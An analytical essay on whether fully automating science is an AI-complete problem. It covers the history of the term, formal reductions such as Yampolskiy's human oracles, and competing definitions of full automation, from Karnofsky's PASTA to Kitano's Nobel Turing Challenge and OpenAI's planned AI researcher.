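# Is fully automating science an AI-complete problem?

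## What "AI-complete" means and why science is said to qualify

Computer scientists call a problem "AI-complete" when they think only a machine with general, human-level intelligence could solve it. More exactly, an AI-complete problem is one that humans can solve and that every other problem humans can solve could be converted into, so a machine that could solve it could also solve the rest. The traditional examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a person does.

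Science is a more recent candidate for AI-completeness. Programs now propose hypotheses, run experiments and draft papers, and some researchers aim to automate all scientific work. If doing so is an AI-complete problem, solving it would also produce a machine that can do more or less all other human intellectual work. Otherwise, a collection of narrower tools might be enough, and automated science would not be a sign that human-level AI was close.

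### Where the term comes from

Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s on the model of "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, the study of how much computing time and memory problems take. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. For example, anyone can confirm that a given route visits forty cities in under 5,000 kilometres, but no one knows a method that finds such routes quickly in every case. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast procedure can turn any case of any other NP problem into a case of it. The route problem is NP-complete, so a fast way of solving it would also give a fast way of solving timetabling, packing and thousands of other seemingly unrelated problems. In Montalvo's analogy, the problems that people can solve by thinking take the place of NP.

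Erik Mueller called daydreaming another "AI-complete" problem in his 1987 doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, and explained that a solution to any one problem in AI would solve all the others. A year later, in a footnote to *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, Mallery (1988) credited the term to Montalvo and defined it as describing a problem as hard as making computers as intelligent as people. He used it to explain why programs that fully understood political texts might be a long way off. In March 1991, Eric Raymond added the term to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. The entry defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution requires creating a human-level intelligence or, more bluntly, one that is "just too hard".

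These claims differ slightly. Mueller said that solving one problem would solve the others. Raymond's entry is about what must exist before a problem can be solved, and Mallery's gloss is only about difficulty. The distinction hardly matters for NP-complete problems, because mathematicians have proved that they reduce to one another. But nobody in the 1980s had a reduction from, say, vision to daydreaming. Roman Yampolskiy later proposed a formal definition, but everyday use has stayed loose. In *AI-Complete*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, Alex_Altair and Costanza R equate solving such a problem with creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), and add that people mostly use the word to convey how hard something is.

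The evidence for the label was a run of failures. The 1993 Jargon File entry for *AI-complete* says that vision and language may look as though engineers could split them into separate parts, but that all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the problems seemed to require. The 2003 edition repeats the sentence with only the year changed. Repeated failure is fair evidence that a problem is hard, but much weaker evidence that solving it requires human-level intelligence, and the same caution applies to science.

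Mallery also describes the programs that gave researchers this impression, the expert systems that made up most commercial AI in the 1980s. They drew conclusions about a field from 300 to 15,000 hand-written rules. By his account, they worked when the field was narrow, changed little and held no relevant facts that the programmers had left out. Outside those limits they failed abruptly, a fault researchers named brittleness. They could not recognise when their rules did not cover a case, or learn from such cases. Doctors verified a medical expert system's diagnosis themselves before acting on it. An expert system is a clear example of a bounded system, which is built for a defined set of tasks and does not carry over to others.

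### General intelligence and the quarrel over it

General intelligence, which a bounded system lacks, is the ability to do roughly the whole range of cognitive tasks that humans can do, including unfamiliar ones. This definition is workable but not generally agreed. Mallery noted in 1988 that AI had no generally accepted definition of intelligence and that many major figures declined to offer a working one.

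Later definitions are not much better. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* includes one from OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and distinguished narrow systems from general ones. They did not specify which tasks to test, or how many a system has to master to count as general. This is a problem for the question about science, which presupposes a line between narrow and general. A machine that could do all of chemistry and nothing else could count as either, depending on where one drew the line.

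A good deal of research also requires physical work away from a computer. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the magazine that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would go on struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. *Airalogy* (2025) gives the example of genetic editing in mice, where an AI system could propose hundreds of imaginative methods but no available robot could skilfully handle a live mouse to carry one out. A machine might therefore have general intelligence in this sense and still be unable to do some experiments, in which case automating all of science takes more than general intelligence.

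Some psychologists, including Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. Gopnik's reason is that different problems require different abilities, and strength in one can come at the expense of another. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but, for the same reason, are poor long-term planners. If she is right, one would have to ask which mix of abilities science requires, and whether a machine could have that mix without the other abilities, instead of asking whether science requires general intelligence.

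At the other extreme, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that machines with general intelligence already exist. They use a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, and they infer this ability from behaviour, as people do with one another. Tim Maudlin, replying under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right outputs and that no one would think it intelligent. Ned Block had made a similar point against Alan Turing's 1950 test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains. Maudlin's objection can be set aside here, because automating science depends on what a machine can do, not on whether it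 counts as intelligent.

The word "almost" is harder to set aside, because a machine could meet the *Nature* definition and still not replace a scientist. Chen and his co-authors concede that present language models do not form independent goals or act unprompted, and they compare such models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Scientists also have to come up with their own questions.

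### The stages of research

Accounts of research mostly describe the same sequence of steps. In *Creativity in AI* (2024), a survey, the researcher starts with a scientific question or idea, formulates a hypothesis from it, designs and runs experiments, analyses the results to see whether the hypothesis holds up, and communicates the findings to other scientists. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, describes something closer to a loop. His "AI Scientists", machines capable of automating science, form hypotheses, deduce their consequences, design and run experiments, interpret the results and revise their beliefs, which leads to new hypotheses.

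King's list of steps begins with the hypothesis, but by then somebody has usually chosen a topic. This choice is easy to overlook because it leaves so little trace in the finished paper. For example, *The AI Scientist* (2024) presents a program of the same name as the first fully automated pipeline for producing papers from end to end. The program comes up with ideas, searches the literature, plans and repeats experiments, writes and reviews a manuscript, adds the result to an archive and begins again. But someone first gives it a broad research direction and a simple initial codebase.

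### The argument in four premises

People have claimed that parts of science, as well as science as a whole, are AI-complete. In the headline of a 2017 *Wired* article, for example, Nick Stockton claimed that if AI could fix peer review, it could do anything.

1. Full automation of science leaves no research task to a human.
2. Research includes tasks that draw on judgment, planning, learning, communication and broad knowledge.
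3. Research calls for each of these abilities in its general form.
4. Together, in their general form, these abilities amount to general intelligence.

It follows that anything that fully automates science has general intelligence. This makes fully automating science AI-complete in the Jargon File's sense, meaning that it requires human-level intelligence. Showing that it is AI-complete in Mueller's sense would require a different argument, namely that any human task can be restated as a research problem.

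The opening premise is partly a definition, but the argument depends on it. *AI4Research* (2025) uses "full-automatic discovery" to mean that AI carries out the whole loop from hypothesis through experiment and analysis to feedback. That is demanding, but a person could still choose the question. If any task stays with a person, that person can supply whatever ability the machine lacks, and the rest of the argument no longer applies. Current practice combines human and AI work in this way. In a chapter for a 2025 workshop on the economics of science, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl examine the "jagged frontier" of AI in research, the uneven line between what it does well and what it does badly, and emphasise how much scientists' own expertise matters in using it.

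The premise about what research draws on rests on a distinction between tasks and abilities. A task is a piece of work, such as writing a grant application, and an ability is something the work requires, such as language or planning. Research judgment is the ability to decide which questions are worth pursuing, which results to believe and when to stop. Designing an experiment takes planning, and responding to an unexpected result takes learning. The need for broad knowledge is harder to predict. Suppose a biologist's cell cultures die every weekend. An analysis of the records will find the pattern, but guessing that the heating goes off on Friday night takes some knowledge of buildings and caretakers. Few people on either side of the debate dispute that research includes tasks like these.

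They do dispute how general the abilities have to be. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, planned superbly within chess but could not plan anything else. Research planning may be a similarly narrow skill. The main reason to think otherwise is that research deals, more or less by design, with cases nobody has met before, and Mallery's expert systems failed on such cases. Those systems are only partial evidence, though, because they ran on hand-written rules, whereas a program that learns from data does not depend on its makers to foresee every case. An essay in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* names the extraction and representation of knowledge as a main bottleneck in automating science, and adds that an AGI could do it for all domains. That makes AGI sufficient for this step, but the argument that automating science is AI-complete depends on AGI being necessary.

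The last premise can seem doubtful because the five abilities leave out much of what people do, such as reading facial expressions or telling jokes. Its defenders can reply that a machine able to learn anything a person can learn could learn these too. The argument then depends mostly on learning. If research requires only some narrower kind of learning, the step from the abilities to general intelligence fails.

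On the opposing view, science is a bounded set of skills that separate systems could cover between them. Some who hold it think of discovery as search through a predefined space of possible answers, and they reject the claim that research requires each ability in its general form. Others would divide research among many specialised programs. They can grant that science as a whole uses every ability on the list but reject the final premise, because a collection of systems may have all the abilities between them while no member has general intelligence. Both groups can take some encouragement from the specialised systems for chemistry, biology and physics that already exist alongside the general ones, as *A Survey of AI Scientists* (2025) documents, although their existence does not show that they add up to the whole of science. King thinks the central problem is no longer whether machines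 can perform the individual components of science but how to integrate them. Someone who thinks science is bounded will take this to mean that the hard part is over, while someone who thinks it AI-complete will suspect that integration is the part that requires general intelligence.

Defenders of AI-completeness dispute that anyone can define the set of skills, or the space of answers, in advance. *The AI Scientist* notes that earlier attempts to automate research relied on carefully constraining the space of potential discoveries, which took substantial human expertise and design. If a person has to set those limits again for each new problem, part of the research is still being done by a human.

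## Whether every human task can be turned into a research question

If the four-premise argument is sound, automating science takes human-level intelligence. Science is AI-complete in Mueller's stronger sense only if any human task could be restated as a research question and completed by giving that question to an automated scientist. Whether this is possible depends on what counts as restating one problem as another. Several computer scientists have tried to define this precisely, including Yampolskiy, who converted a handful of problems in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012).

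### Early attempts at a definition

In the 2003 paper *CAPTCHA*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues designed tests that most people pass and current programs fail, such as reading a distorted word before opening an email account. They wanted to prove that any program that beat such a test would also solve an open problem in AI, so they had to define what counts as one.

"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" defines an AI problem as a set of cases, a probability distribution over those cases, and a function that gives the right answer to each one. In a test that asks people to read distorted words, the cases are the images, the distribution reflects how the test picks them, and the function gives the word in each image. Some fraction of humans, however small, must be able to answer correctly at more than a chosen rate. A program solves the problem if it reaches that rate within a time limit.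 The problem is hard if no current program solves it and the AI community agrees that such a program is difficult to find.

A problem is "hard" in this sense only until somebody writes a program that solves it. Von Ahn and colleagues accepted this, and compared it to cryptography, which relies on a similar agreement that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. They did not think a stronger guarantee was available. From a mechanistic point of view, the human brain is itself a program, so nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test that humans pass. They also asked readers not to inspect their definition "with a philosophical eye". Šekrst (2020), in *AI-Completeness*, replies that the definition needs that inspection, because solving such problems would amount to building a machine with human-like understanding.

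Most experts would probably agree that automating science is hard, but the rest of the definition fits science badly. It assumes a set of cases with known answers, and nobody yet has the answers to open research questions. The definition does suit research in one respect, because von Ahn and colleagues put no limit on how long humans may take to solve an AI problem, even if one has to imagine them living for hundreds of years.

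Their definition also doesn't connect AI problems to one another. They use a reduction, but only between a test and the single problem it is based on.

*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) instead adds a person to the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Theorists often imagine a Turing machine with an "oracle", a black box that answers questions of a certain kind on request. In Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted Turing machine, the oracle is a human. According to Yampolskiy, the simplest version they described immediately answers any question within its abilities, while others take time, give the right answer only with some probability, or do better when paid.

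The work needed to solve a problem is then a pair of numbers, one for the human and one for the machine. Šekrst gives these values for some problems. Recognising printed text probably takes a fixed amount of human work, however long the text is, while the machine's work grows with the length. A Turing test of *n* sentences takes work proportional to *n* from both the human and the machine, provided the human remembers the conversation. If the machine has to send the whole conversation again at every turn, its work grows with the square of *n*. For 100 sentences, it would send roughly 1 + 2 + ... + 100 = 5,050 sentences instead of 100.

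Crouser, Hescott and Chang (2014) later proposed their own model for measuring human effort within an algorithm in *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation*, and used it to compare existing systems that rely on people. Measures like these treat automation as a matter of degree, with science fully automated when the human share of the work is zero.

The amount of human work a problem takes does not determine whether solving it would solve other problems. Amir did want a theory relating the fundamental problems of AI to one another. According to a University of Illinois description of his project, he thought that researchers who split these problems into parts and solved each in isolation were missing the core difficulty. People who think science is AI-complete make the same complaint about dividing research into skills. Shahaf and Amir also gave an early example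 of a reduction. Software that reads text aloud turns any problem of understanding writing into one of understanding speech, so a machine that fully understood speech could use it to understand writing too.

A third group, Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz (2010), proposed a classification in *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems*, starting from the impression that problems such as translation are all hard in a similar way. As Yampolskiy summarises their scheme, some problems are of no interest to researchers in general intelligence. Others are "AGI-Bound", meaning that they require human-level intelligence. A problem is "AGI-Hard" if it is at least as hard as every AGI-Bound problem. If the four premises are true, automated science is AGI-Bound. To show that it is also AGI-Hard, one would have to show that it is at least as hard as every other AGI-Bound problem, usually by a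 reduction.

### Yampolskiy's definitions and the two oracles

Yampolskiy's human oracle is a function that takes in a string of characters and returns another, as a cooperative person at a terminal would. It has two versions. HumanBest can compute anything that the union of all human minds can compute, so it has every cognitive ability that any person has. HumanAverage returns the average decision of all human minds as the number of minds goes to infinity.

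An AI problem, for Yampolskiy, is one that a human oracle can solve. A problem C is AI-complete if it has two properties:

1. C is an AI problem.
2. Some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into C.

Complexity theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A problem is AI-hard if an AI-complete problem reduces to it. An AI-hard problem need not be solvable by humans.

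The oracle works only with strings, so "every human task" here means every task a person could do through a keyboard and screen. This excludes handling a laboratory mouse, for example. Yampolskiy also lets the oracle use a computer only to convert data into a form people can take in, such as playing a file of ones and zeros as a video. Any further use would make the class a mix of human and computer abilities.

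### The Turing test, chess and programming

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. Humans can pass it by definition, since it measures whether a performance is human-like. To show that every other AI problem converts into it, he notes that any problem the human oracle can solve has a string as its input and another as its solution. An examiner can therefore ask the input as a question and treat the solution as the expected answer. This conversion takes hardly any computation, and a machine that could pass every such test would have solved every AI problem.

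The proof is less secure than it looks because the result depends on which oracle the examiner has in mind. Suppose the question is how to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. At least one person has done it, so HumanBest can too. The average person would say they had no idea, and a machine that said the same would pass for an ordinary person without having proved anything. An ordinary Turing test therefore covers only what HumanAverage can do. To cover HumanBest, the examiner would have to expect the best answer any human could give, which is a much harder test than Turing's. Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?* uses a standard in between, restating Turing's proposal as the claim that routinely winning his imitation game against "competent" humans is AI-complete.

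Since the Turing test is AI-complete, Yampolskiy can show that other problems are AI-hard by reducing it to them. For question answering, he turns each of the examiner's remarks into a question and uses the solver's answer as the reply. This works only if the questions can refer back to earlier ones. Otherwise, he says, even machines of the time could do question answering, and he cites Watson, the IBM program that did very well against human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He then reduces question answering to speech understanding, using the same text-to-speech software that Shahaf and Amir used. Humans can do both tasks, so both are AI-complete.

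Chess is not AI-complete by Yampolskiy's rule of thumb, which is to ask whether an instance of the problem could encode anything an examiner might say. A starting position on a standard board holds too little information. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, so a position carries at most about 237 bits, or some thirty characters of text. A program could spread a longer question over several positions, but the best moves in those positions would be unrelated to the answer. Deep Blue also won at chess without having general intelligence.

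A remark about the brain by von Ahn and colleagues exposes a weakness in the second property of the definition. If the brain is a program that runs in polynomial time, then a fast algorithm for every AI problem already exists, even though nobody knows how to write it down. That algorithm could "convert" an examiner's question into a chess problem by working out the answer and then picking any chess position. Read literally, the definition would then make chess AI-complete. Similarly, in complexity theory, if every NP problem turned out to have a fast solution, nearly all of them would become NP-complete. The obvious remedy is to require that the conversion take no intelligence of its own. Passing a string along or reading it aloud meets that requirement, and a reduction for science should too.

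Programming is Yampolskiy's example of a problem that is AI-hard but not AI-complete. He defines it as turning a description in ordinary language into a working program that meets all the requirements, including unstated ones, such as that a game of tic-tac-toe should not take minutes to make each move. Programming is AI-hard because a solver for it could be used to pass the Turing test. For each remark from the examiner, one could give the solver the earlier transcript, ask for a program whose reply would be indistinguishable from an average human's, and run that program to get the reply.

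Yampolskiy denies that programming is AI-complete because many programming assignments are beyond the human oracle. His example is writing a program that passes the Turing test, which nobody was known to be able to do. The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop, is a similar case. It is at least as hard as every problem in NP but, as Šekrst explains, it is not NP-complete, because no algorithm can settle it in every case. Yampolskiy's example is less permanent because it depended on what people could program in 2012, and language models have since become much better at both programming and conversation.

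### A reduction for science

Yampolskiy lists fifteen other problems that are probably AI-complete, including dreaming, foreign policy and machine translation, but science is not on the list. The reduction below is this report's own, modelled on his reduction for programming.

Let the problem of science be to take any research question, in ordinary language, and return a well-supported answer, with whatever observation and experiment that requires. Suppose a machine solves this problem. It can then take a Turing test as follows:

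1. The examiner makes a remark S.
2. A simple program puts S, along with the conversation so far, into a fixed form of words: "How would an average person reply to S?"
3. The automated scientist investigates this question and reports the most likely reply.
4. The simple program sends that reply to the examiner.

Suppose S is "My neighbour has cut down my hedge. Should I say anything?" How people would typically answer is a real, if minor, question in social psychology. The conversion in step 2 adds the same few words to every S, so it takes little computation and no intelligence. If the automated scientist answers all such questions correctly, the machine passes the test. Fully automating science is then at least as hard as passing the test, a problem that Yampolskiy classes as AI-complete.

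The same wording works for tasks other than conversation. "How would a good translator put this letter into Portuguese?" turns a translation into a question about translators, and "How would an experienced solicitor word this clause?" does the same for legal drafting. Replacing the average person with the best one extends the method from HumanAverage to HumanBest. These restatements may look artificial, as many reductions in complexity theory do, but that doesn't make them any worse. However, a restatement must still leave the work to the solver, and this requirement causes problems for the method.

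### Where the reduction breaks

The automated scientist could answer "How would an average person reply to S?" by running a survey, which is a respectable scientific method and the obvious one for this question. It could put S to a few thousand people on a site such as Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks that computers do badly, and report the most common reply. Since HumanAverage is by definition an average over many minds, this comes close to building the oracle itself. For the letter, the automated scientist could hire a translator and report what the translator wrote.

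In that case the machine passes the test without being able to converse or translate. Unlike Block's objection to the Turing test, this one still applies when the question is only what a machine can do, because here people do the task. In Shahaf and Amir's terms, the human share of the work is not zero, and it rises with every sentence. The reduction shows only that a machine with a population to consult can do what the population can do.

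Requiring that full automation leave no research task to a human does not close the loophole, because the machine could still survey people, who would be subjects and not researchers. If it were forbidden to consult anybody, it could not do psychology, but neither could a human psychologist under the same rule. A time limit of a few seconds, which is how quickly conversation requires a reply, would also rule out surveys, but it would rule out almost all other research too.

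The best repair is to let the machine study people in general but not present S itself to them. It would then have to predict replies to remarks that nobody had investigated, which would require something like a working model of how people think and talk. The reduction works under this rule, but the rule is artificial, because a scientist who could find out by asking, and had no reason not to, would ask.

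Even if we accept the repair, the reduction doesn't apply to a machine that automates only one field. A machine that fully automated algebra would state conjectures, prove theorems and perhaps judge which ones were interesting, but the question about the hedge can't naturally be posed as a problem in algebra. That question belongs to science only because science includes the study of people. The reduction also wouldn't apply to a machine that automated physics, chemistry and most of biology, although many people would say that such a machine had automated most of science.

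In a 1992 encyclopedia entry that Yampolskiy quotes, Stuart Shapiro similarly said that interpreting images may need general intelligence if "interpreting" is defined broadly enough. "Science" can also be defined broadly or narrowly.

Mathematics as a whole is a less clear case than algebra. In *AI-completeness*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, John McCarthy (2007) wrote that he thought the idea of AI-completeness worthwhile, although nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete. He suggested that deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid might be AI-complete. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about all things of some kind, or about the existence of at least one, and a sentence is valid if it is true under every interpretation of its terms. McCarthy pointed out that someone who could decide validity, and could also find the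 examples that make an existence claim true, could solve any problem that can be formulated in the language, including problems that use set theory. He acknowledged that no algorithm can decide validity in every case.

His candidate moves the difficulty to the phrase "can be formulated". Nobody knows how to write "How would an average person reply to S?" in first-order logic. In principle one could describe a brain in equations and ask what it would do next, but finding the equations would be most of the work. The conversion would then require a great deal of intelligence, which a reduction is not supposed to require.

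Some scientific problems are also beyond every human. Predicting how a billion molecules in a fluid will move takes far more arithmetic than anyone could do by hand. Scientists do such calculations on computers every day, but Yampolskiy's oracle may use a computer only to convert data, so the problem falls outside his class of AI problems. Von Ahn and colleagues' definition might include some of these calculations, since it allows a human as many centuries as it takes. Other questions, such as whether a given sentence of first-order logic is valid, have no general method of solution. Science as a whole therefore lacks the first of Yampolskiy's two properties. If the reduction works, science, like programming, is AI-hard but not AI-complete.

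This is the least serious objection. A machine that solves an AI-hard problem still solves every AI problem, so calling automated science AI-hard instead of AI-complete doesn't weaken the inference to general intelligence. Someone who prefers the word "complete" can restrict science to the questions that humans could answer unaided. The survey is a more serious objection because it breaks the link between automating science and having the abilities of people who do other work.

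### Completeness after a delay

Fully automating science may be AI-complete in a weaker, delayed sense, because science includes AI research and an automated scientist could eventually build a system with general intelligence, whatever it lacked at the start. Suppose a machine can do all of science but cannot hold a conversation, tell a joke or draft a contract. Someone could still ask it to work out how to build a machine that can. If it is as good at AI research as at the rest of science, and if general intelligence in a machine is possible, it should eventually find out how and write the program.

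Yampolskiy used the assignment "write a program to pass the Turing test" to show that programming goes beyond what humans can do. That assignment is also the most direct way to get from a machine that solves programming to one that does everything else. Eric Drexler's idea of an AI service that develops new AI services is similar. The survey does not help the machine here either, since the public does not know how to build a general AI.

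In the delayed sense, unlike in an ordinary reduction, the conversion happens only once. Once the general system exists, people can give it their other tasks directly, without restating them as research questions. In complexity theory, a delay that does not grow with the length of the input hardly matters, however long it is. In practice it matters a lot, because it might last a month or thirty years, and in the meantime the world would have automated science without general AI.

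Automating AI research would lead to general AI only under certain conditions. Human scientists have general intelligence and have worked on AI since the 1950s, so a machine that only matched them would have the same prospects of success, though it might work faster or run in many copies. The automation must also cover all of AI research, including the choice of which lines of work to pursue. And the machine would need enough computing power to test its designs, which good research judgment cannot replace.

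If the conditions hold, someone who believes that a collection of bounded systems could cover all of science can accept the delayed sense without giving up that belief. No system in the collection would have general intelligence until the collection built one that did. The disagreement with those who think science is AI-complete would then be about whether general intelligence has to come before automated science or could follow from it. The delayed sense also depends entirely on AI research. A machine that fully automated that field could build a general AI even if it could do nothing else, whereas fully automating chemistry would not be enough.

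## What would count as fully automating science

People could reasonably say that a machine had automated a science if it did all of AI research or all of chemistry, but only automating AI research is likely to lead to general AI. Whether fully automating science takes general intelligence therefore depends on what people mean by the phrase.

If automating science is AI-complete, then any machine that fully automates science has general intelligence. This claim is easier to defend the more "fully automates science" requires. If the machine must do everything that scientists do, in every field and without help, general intelligence follows almost immediately. But such a machine may be a long way off, and the claim then doesn't apply to the less complete kinds of automation that would probably come first. A looser definition sets a milestone that could be reached sooner, but makes it harder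 to argue that reaching it takes general intelligence.

Definitions of full automation can differ on whether it covers one field or all of them, and whether it includes work done by hand. They can also differ on whether the machine must work as scientists do or only match their results, and whether those results should be as good as an average scientist's or a leading one's. Other differences include how much of the work people may keep, in which roles, and whether the machine has to be a single system. Most proposed definitions cover only some of these points.

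### Which work the definition covers

One of the broadest definitions is PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2021, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, for AI that could essentially automate "all of the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advancement". This includes technological work such as designing a manufacturing process. However, it covers only the activities needed for faster progress, so a PASTA would not have to lecture to undergraduates, as many scientists do for much of their week. Karnofsky chose the term partly to avoid the debate over AGI, and he thinks PASTA might be narrower than AGI, though he does not say which human abilities it could lack.

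Others have started from one field. In *Artificial intelligence to win the Nobel Prize and beyond*, Hiroaki Kitano (2016) called for an AI system that could make Nobel-worthy discoveries in the biomedical sciences. In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), he dropped the restriction to biomedicine and proposed developing AI Scientists "capable of autonomously carrying out research to make major scientific discoveries" and of winning a Nobel Prize by 2050. He would still begin with the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes, because hypotheses about them have a regular form. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI plans to build by March 2028 is also meant for a single field. Its purpose, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is progress "on deep learning and alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

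Restricting the definition to one field does not necessarily limit the range of abilities needed. Algebra may need little from outside mathematics, but a machine that automated clinical medicine would have to persuade patients to join trials and recognize when they might have stopped taking their tablets.

Fields also differ in how easily a machine can check its own work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, finds high autonomy more credible where computers can run the work and quickly verify the results than where claims depend on physical experiments or long delays. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Marinka Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where programs that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have made progress on problems open for decades, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. When checking is quick and easy,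 trial and error can replace some of a researcher's judgment. The first fields that machines fully automate may therefore be those where success is the weakest evidence of general intelligence.

Definitions also differ on whether to include physical work. Karnofsky's definition of PASTA covers any human activity that progress needs. But to explain how PASTA might come about, he imagines training an AI to play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", scored by human judges. Its moves include downloading papers and writing instructions for new experiments, which a person could do at a keyboard. Kitano's AI Scientist includes hardware. The issue hardly arises for OpenAI, because AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. Including laboratory work makes full automation much harder to achieve without making it much better evidence of general intelligence, at least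 on the common definitions that leave out physical work.

### Matching scientists' methods or their results

Kitano wants his AI Scientist to generate and test as many hypotheses as it can, without deciding in advance which of them matter, in the expectation that a few will. He does not want it to copy human scientists, who, he argues, try to maximise the chance that a discovery will be significant. Stan Jastrzębski of Molecule.one, which runs a robotic chemistry laboratory, has a similar aim. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that his team is building something that is quite unlike human discovery and does not need to compete with people.

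Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Practice of Science*, define scientific practice as the methods and processes that scientists use "to acquire knowledge about the natural world". By this definition, automating science means automating those methods and processes. But they do not think a machine has to acquire knowledge the way a person would, and point out that aircraft fly without flapping their wings.

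If the machine must work as scientists do, fully automating science is almost trivially AI-complete. Scientists learn new subjects from textbooks, argue with colleagues and drop hypotheses after casual conversations. A machine that did all this would have the general form of most of the abilities in the four-premise argument. If only the results matter, the machine may be able to make up for lacking some of those abilities by trying more possibilities. For example, a machine that can run all thousand possible reactions doesn't need the judgment a chemist uses to choose which ten to run.

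There is also more than one idea of what a result is. One is a paper that other scientists accept. The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* reports that a program called The AI Scientist wrote a paper that passed the first round of peer review for a leading AI conference. Just over two-thirds of the human-written papers also passed that round, so the program met roughly the standard of an ordinary researcher, and in only one paper.

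Kitano does not expect AI Scientists to make all major discoveries, only that some of their discoveries should deserve a Nobel Prize or better. Narrow systems can already contribute at that level. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structures of proteins and does little else, earned Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a share of a Nobel Prize in 2024. But people chose the problem and built the program to solve it. Kitano's requirement that AI Scientists work "autonomously" is therefore much more demanding than the prize standard.

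The quality of work a machine must match is separate from the number of fields it must cover. A machine as good as the average scientist in every field would cover more subjects than any person ever has, but it couldn't do the work of leading scientists. If "fully" includes the best work in every field, the machine has to match something like Yampolskiy's HumanBest, which combines the abilities of all human minds. That is a much higher standard than what most people mean by general intelligence.

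Kitano's challenge has two goals. The first is to make discoveries autonomously and at scale, which exhaustive search might achieve without general intelligence. The second requires research judgment and communication, because the system must choose research topics strategically and explain a discovery's value, methods, reasoning and possible implications for society.

Kitano leaves open whether a machine that met both goals would be indistinguishable from a leading human scientist or would make discoveries in a pattern unlike any human's. If it were indistinguishable, it would probably pass the Feigenbaum test, a variation on the Turing test in which the machine has to pass for an expert in some field. A convincing online persona might be enough to pass. Nobody has met Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, yet people took his contribution seriously when it appeared online. Kitano would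 consider the challenge practically achieved when somebody had to warn the Nobel committee about possible confusion over who its candidates were. Passing for an expert among experts is narrower than passing for a person in open conversation, so a machine that fooled the committee could still be a bounded system.

Musslick and colleagues say that science ultimately aims at understanding, which it reaches through "description, prediction, explanation, and control" of the natural world. A complex model may predict which new materials will be stable without anyone understanding why. An engineer may not mind, but the paper suggests that in basic science, human understanding may be worth more than better predictions. On this view, a machine that produced correct results nobody could follow would not have automated science. It would also have to explain the results to people, which is harder to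 do by exhaustive search than finding them.

### What people may still do

The four-premise argument requires that people do no research at all. Musslick and colleagues require less, since they define automation as the use of technology to perform tasks "with minimal human intervention". They also think people ought to stay involved in some parts of science. Choosing a research question means weighing what society needs, and because those needs change, one can argue that humans should always be involved. They conclude that fully automating such choices might be undesirable as well as impractical.

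They list four things that make a scientific task hard to automate:

- The information it needs may be unreliable or unreadable for machines, as when a researcher gets an idea from colleagues' opinions and news articles.
- The computation may take too long.
- It may require elaborate equipment.
- Its goal may be subjective, as when the choice between two models comes down to taste.

Only some of these obstacles bear on AI-completeness. Elaborate equipment is mostly an engineering problem, and a calculation too long for a computer is usually too long for a person as well. The messy information and subjective goals are stronger reasons to think science is AI-complete.

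OpenAI's milestones would leave people more of the work than their names suggest. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *OpenAI's Plan*). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, described the researcher as "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* called the researcher "fully autonomous".

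In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had its intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then it described the system planned for 2028 as one that can "work under human supervision". A supervised system could still be autonomous if the supervisor only watched, but people at the company still set the research priorities, "judge which ideas and results to pursue" and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Research judgment consists of decisions much like these, so the intern could lack judgment entirely and still meet OpenAI's definition.

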